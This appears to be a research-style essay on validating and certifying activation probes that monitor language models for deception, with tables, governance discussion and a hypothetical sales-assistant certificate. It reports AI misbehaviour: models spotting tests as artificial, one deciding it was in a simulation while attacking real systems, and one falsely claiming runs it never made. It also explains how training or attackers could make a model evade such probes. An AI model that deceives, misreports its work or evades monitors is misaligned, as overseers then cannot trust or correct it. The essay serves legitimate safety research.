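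Voita and Titov's description length also measures the effort of learning, which matters when labelled cases are scarce. Whitney and colleagues object that its rankings can reverse as the dataset grows, and prefer to report how many examples a probe needs to reach an acceptable loss. That number is also more useful for planning how many cases to label.

Elazar and colleagues argue for testing causal use because probe accuracy did not predict how much BERT's performance depended on a property. One objection is that erasing a property often removes other information too, and that different erasure methods gave very different estimates of how much BERT relies on grammatical relations. More precise methods and random controls address much of this objection, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

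The teams that run monitors mostly judge them by how well they work in deployment. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for instance, ask whether expressive probes trained on a large, varied set of falsehoods can compete with other monitors in deployment. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the main objection, which is that good results on data like the training data can't show whether a probe learned the behaviour or only features that accompany it. Testing on whole scenarios left out of training partly answers this objection, but the tests can't include a kind of deception that nobody has thought of.

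### Must a monitor read something the model uses?

Barez and colleagues hold that a detector needs only a reliable signal. A smoke detector works because nearly every house fire produces smoke, even though clearing the smoke wouldn't put out the fire.

The opposing view is that a signal with no role in the behaviour will be the first to fail when conditions change. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) gives some reason for concern. It tested published deception probes on honest texts written to look deceptive, such as sarcasm and recited false statements, and the probes often flagged them as deceptive. The paper asks for causal evidence before anyone concludes that such a probe detects an intent to deceive.

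Both arguments leave out part of the problem, because unused signals differ from one another and so do used ones. A deception probe might detect any of these:

| Signal | Would erasing it stop the deception in the test data? | When the monitor fails |
|---|---|---|
| An intention to mislead | Yes | The model deceives by another route |
| A trace that deceiving leaves in the activations | No | Deceiving no longer leaves the trace |
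| An instruction to lie | Yes | The model lies without instructions |
| A prompt tag that happens to accompany lies | No | The tag is missing, or appears with honest replies |

An operator would want a monitor that detects the intention or the trace, not the instruction or the tag. A probe that detects the instruction to lie would still pass an erasure experiment, because models in the test data lie in response to that instruction. Goyal and colleagues suspect that their probes partly detected this instruction, which would help explain why the probes did much worse on other kinds of lie. A causal result, like a correlation, holds only for the inputs tested.

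It may even hold for fewer of them. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined individual features of a model that had to complete sentences with the right name. Feature 622 remained a reliable sign that the model was about to answer "Mary" when the researchers reworded the prompts, but intervening on it to suppress "Mary" was much less robust to rewording. The model could also produce "Mary" through other features, so a monitor that relied on feature 622 would miss those cases.

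The same thing could happen with deception. Suppose a model deceives by one internal route in 90% of test cases and by a second route in the rest, but in deployment the split is 40% to 60%. A monitor that detects 95% of the deception by the first route and none by the second has a recall of 85.5% in the test and 38% in deployment. Another monitor detects a trace that both routes leave, and catches 80% of cases in both settings. An erasure experiment would favour the first monitor, although the second catches more than twice as much deception in deployment.

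Evidence from deception probes also suggests that detecting a behaviour and controlling it can require different directions. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports this difference in models that deceive on instruction and in models that deceive unprompted.

Researchers have also made probes more robust without checking whether the model uses the signals they detect. Yoo and Skapars found that choosing directions by a language model's descriptions improved transfer to new settings, but choosing them by a probe's weights didn't, even when the probe came from the new setting. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) prompted a model to adopt harmful and harmless personas and found the main directions along which its activations differed. Across ten datasets, probes limited to those directions generalised better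 than probes on the full activations.

None of these experiments directly tests whether unused signals fail first. Researchers could test this by taking many probes with equal test scores, intervening along each one's direction, and comparing how far recall falls on new traffic for probes that pass the intervention and probes that fail it.

The case for causal evidence is strongest when training or an attacker could defeat the monitor. If developers penalise a model whenever the probe raises an alarm, training can remove a signal that the model doesn't use and leave the deception intact. Removing a signal that the deception depends on should be harder, though the model might learn to carry the same information in a form that the probe can't extract. The same reasoning applies to attackers who search for prompts that the probe doesn't flag.

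Read-validation is a good compromise for ordinary monitoring. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) uses it as one of two causal tests for sparse autoencoder features. It checks that a detector responds to what it is supposed to detect, while the other test, write-validation, checks that intervening along the detector's direction changes that thing. In five cases, a feature passed one test with a specificity score between 143 and 310 and scored zero on the other. The paper recommends read-validation for monitoring and write-validation for steering. A monitor has to respond to its target but doesn't have to be able to change it. Correlation alone is too weak a standard, because in one realistic configuration 77% of the features that matched a concept by correlation were candidates for "acting on noise".

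For a deception probe, a read test can use pairs of inputs that differ only in whether the reply is true. A monitor should have to pass such a test, because the test can reveal whether the probe is tracking the prompt tag or the instruction to lie instead. Evidence that the model uses the signal should be required only when the certificate claims that it does, when the operator plans to steer the model along the probe's direction, or when training or attackers will work against the monitor.

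Any intervention result also has to specify what the researchers changed and what they measured. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, ablating the features best aligned with a truth probe flipped 6.1% of the model's answers. Ablating a set of the same size, chosen by both activity and alignment, flipped 17.6%. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), researchers set some features to zero and reran only the probe. As the paper acknowledges, this gives evidence about how the monitor works but not about what causes the model's decision.

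### Which standards each claim needs

Every claim needs at least two kinds of evidence, and a strong result on one doesn't make up for a missing result on another.

| Claim | First requirement | Second requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: a monitor can detect P | Recall at a fixed false-positive rate on kinds of traffic absent from training | A read test on inputs that differ only in P |
| Computation: the model has computed P | More V-information about P from the activations than from the input | More than from an untrained copy of the model |
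| Use: the model acts on P | An intervention that changes the behaviour more than random ones of the same size | Evidence that it changed P and little else |
| Absence: the model lacks P | Failure of the best available probes from several families | Success of the same search on a model known to contain P |

If a text monitor is already running, a detection claim should also include the probe's conditional gain over it. If labelled cases are scarce, the claim should include how many are needed to reach an acceptable loss.

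Everyday wording often combines several claims. For example, "The model knows it is lying" implies at least that the model has computed that its statement is false, and usually that this result affects what it does next. A developer who writes that sentence needs evidence that the model computed this result and uses it, as well as a working probe.

### What governance and laboratories ask for

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that laws increasingly depend on properties that behavioural tests can't establish, such as the absence of hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same results as a model that never had one. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and examined seven closely, including the EU AI Act and California's SB-53. None of the seven gave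 outside evaluators enough access to check every kind of claim. They consider behavioural tests sufficient for narrower claims, such as limits on bias or the presence of a capability.

Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot for claims of the form "the model reliably does this in this context". A developer would supply a linear probe, an activation-patching result, and a comparison showing that the probe's direction or the circuit emerged during safety training. An outside verifier would reproduce all three in a secure environment with a fixed computing budget, and publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. The probe would need an AUROC of at least 0.95, and the ablation would have to shift the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations. They think that probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible now on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and hope that by 2028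 a developer could submit a machine-readable certificate to EU regulators after a 72-hour audit.

The objection they take most seriously is that this could replace weak behavioural evidence with weak internal evidence, since a probe can be reproducible without detecting anything that matters for safety. They reply that agreement between three independent methods is more convincing than any one result. They also say that if the pilot can't produce reproducible evidence, governments should ask developers to prove narrower claims.

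That is a reasonable fallback, but the proposed thresholds need work. The AUROC floor comes from one deception probe's scores in its original tests, but the same recipe averaged 0.689 on Natarajan and colleagues' ten datasets. Even a probe with an AUROC of 0.995 can produce mostly false alarms when harm is rare, so the certificate should also include recall, a false-positive rate and the expected base rate. The pilot's main example is whether a model refuses to help make biological weapons, which evaluators can test largely by asking it. The pilot wouldn't show how to certify that a model has no hidden objective, the problem that motivated it.

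Safety engineers already use safety cases for arguments of this kind. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A probe certificate could be part of a safety case, and it needs the same limits on where it applies.

Legislators have started to ask for internal evidence too. US Representative Casar's office asked Anthropic for "non-transcript evidence" about its models after cybersecurity tests in which Claude attacked real systems. Anthropic replied that one model, Mythos 5, had correctly recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, and had then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The office responded in a follow-up letter that it had asked the company to rule out exactly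 this possibility. Ruling it out would require an absence claim, the hardest kind to support with a probe.

Anthropic gives internal evidence a supporting role in its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. It says it doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive verdict from them alone. Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on the model, and Anthropic thinks they would probably have caught misaligned goals that were active in many contexts, but probably not goals active only in contexts they hadn't studied.

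The report also describes positive controls for the audit as a whole, which combines behavioural and internal methods. In one, a researcher working with an automated agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and didn't flag either of two harmless ones. But Anthropic hadn't trained the three to hide, and they were weaker than Opus 4.6.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, agrees in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. METR is uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the audit. Its main concern is that the model may have recognised the test scenarios as artificial, and it recommends investigating this more deeply.

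Anthropic had tried to reduce this problem by steering the model away from representations of being tested, and ran most of its important evaluations both with and without steering. According to the system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), steering modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse. The model might therefore behave worse when it thinks a situation is real. Anthropic also suggests that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, including in real conversations. Steering changed the behaviour but didn't establish which explanation is right.

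By mid-2026, developers were including evidence from model internals in their headline findings. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that, according to its interpretability analyses, the model is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses plain-English descriptions of activations to check whether the behavioural tests are reliable. In one case, the model claimed that a new game strategy had won "in my runs", but the descriptions indicated that it knew it had never run anything.

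This is useful for finding cases to investigate, but it would be limited as a certificate. The activations came from an early snapshot of the model, and behavioural monitoring had already flagged the transcripts. The game session had no tools for running code, so anyone reading the transcript could have worked out that the result was invented. A certificate would need to show what the activations added beyond the transcript.

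### A specimen certificate

The following certificate is for a hypothetical monitor. A company uses a language model, Model M, as a sales assistant and includes a product sheet in every prompt. The monitor is meant to detect replies that contradict the sheet even though the model answers the same question correctly when a neutral user asks it.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Detection only: the monitor flags false product claims of this kind. It doesn't establish intent, and a reply without an alarm may still be false. |
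| Reader | Linear probe on layer 30, averaged over the tokens of the reply. Developers froze the weights and threshold before testing. |
| Model and traffic | Model M, version 4.2, with two listed system prompts. English conversations of up to 8,000 tokens. Estimated base rate: 1 false reply in 1,000 (range 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 500). |
| Data | Training: 4,000 replies from 16 sales scenarios, half of them false. Test: 400 false and 40,000 honest replies from four other scenarios. A further four scenarios served only to set the threshold. |
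| Baseline gain | 0.19 bits on a balanced test sample. Cross-entropy was 0.33 bits with the existing text monitor's score and 0.14 with the activations added. |
| Examples needed | 1,600 labelled replies to reach a loss of 0.20 bits with both inputs, the highest the company accepts. |
| Read test | 200 pairs with the same reply and a product sheet that made it true or false. The false version scored higher in 181. |
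| Intervention on the model | Erasing the probe's direction changed the rate of false claims from 31% to 30%. Erasing a random direction also gave 30%. Each test used 1,000 conversations. No evidence of use. |
| Recall | 62% (248 of 400) at a false-positive rate of 0.1% (40 of 40,000). By scenario: 78%, 71%, 58% and 41%. The text monitor caught 35% at the same rate. |
| Expected alarms | About 1,620 per million replies, of which 38% are correct. |
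| Expiry | Six months after issue, or earlier if anyone changes the model's weights or numerical precision, adds a system prompt or language, or trains the model on the probe's scores. Also if alarms fall below 800 or rise above 3,000 per million replies. |

The certificate is still valid after the failed intervention because it only makes a claim about detection. But the failure rules out describing the monitor as a detector of what causes the model to mislead customers. With 1,000 conversations per test, the experiment could have missed an effect of a few percentage points.

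The results by scenario matter more than the usual margin of error. For 248 successes in 400 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 57% to 67%, but that assumes future replies come from the same four scenarios. Recall in a fifth scenario could easily fall outside that range, since it was only 41% in one of the four.

The base rate is the other large uncertainty. If 1 reply in 1,000 is false, a million replies would produce 620 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. At 1 in 3,000, the number of correct alarms would fall to about 207, and their share of all alarms would fall from 38% to 17%. The limits on the number of alarms combine the range of base rates with the uncertainty in the recall and the false-positive rate. A count outside those limits would mean that the traffic or the model no longer matched the test.

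*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* similarly recommends that developers tie each sparse autoencoder to the exact model version and data on which they validated it, and repeat the causal tests after retraining it.

Renewing a certificate after an update may not require a whole new dataset. Hollinsworth and colleagues use the context of a conversation to label falsehoods, so the labels still apply when a different model processes the same text. The company could likewise reuse its comparisons with the product sheet, but would have to check again which questions the new model answers correctly for a neutral user. Lee and Kondor transferred safety monitors from one 7-billion-parameter model to another without labels from the second. Their method also identifies which properties the transferred monitors fail to cover. The company could use it to get a replacement probe, but would still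 need to measure that probe's recall and false-positive rate.

### A weak certificate for the same monitor

The company could have described the same probe like this:

> Our deception probe reached an AUROC of 0.99 on held-out data, which shows that the model knows when it is lying. The probe raised no alarms during the safety evaluation, so the model did not deceive anyone.

The AUROC could be accurate. If the probe's scores follow bell curves of equal width, a recall of 62% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.99.

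| Wording | What is missing |
|---|---|
| "Our deception probe" | A definition of deception, the probe family, the layer, and how the probe combines tokens |
| "an AUROC of 0.99" | A threshold, recall, false-positive rate, base rate and text-only baseline |
| "on held-out data" | The model version, the number of cases, and whether the test used new scenarios |
| "the model knows" | Comparisons with the input and an untrained copy, and an intervention that changes the behaviour |
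| "did not deceive anyone" | Recall on the kinds of deception the evaluation could have provoked, and a search with other probe families |
| No expiry conditions | The changes to the model or traffic that would require a new test |

The company could fill in the first three rows from its existing records. It would need new comparisons for the fourth, and its one intervention produced no evidence of use. No rewording could justify the claim that no deception occurred, because at a recall of 62% the monitor would miss both of two independent lies 14% of the time, and 35% of the time in the weakest scenario.
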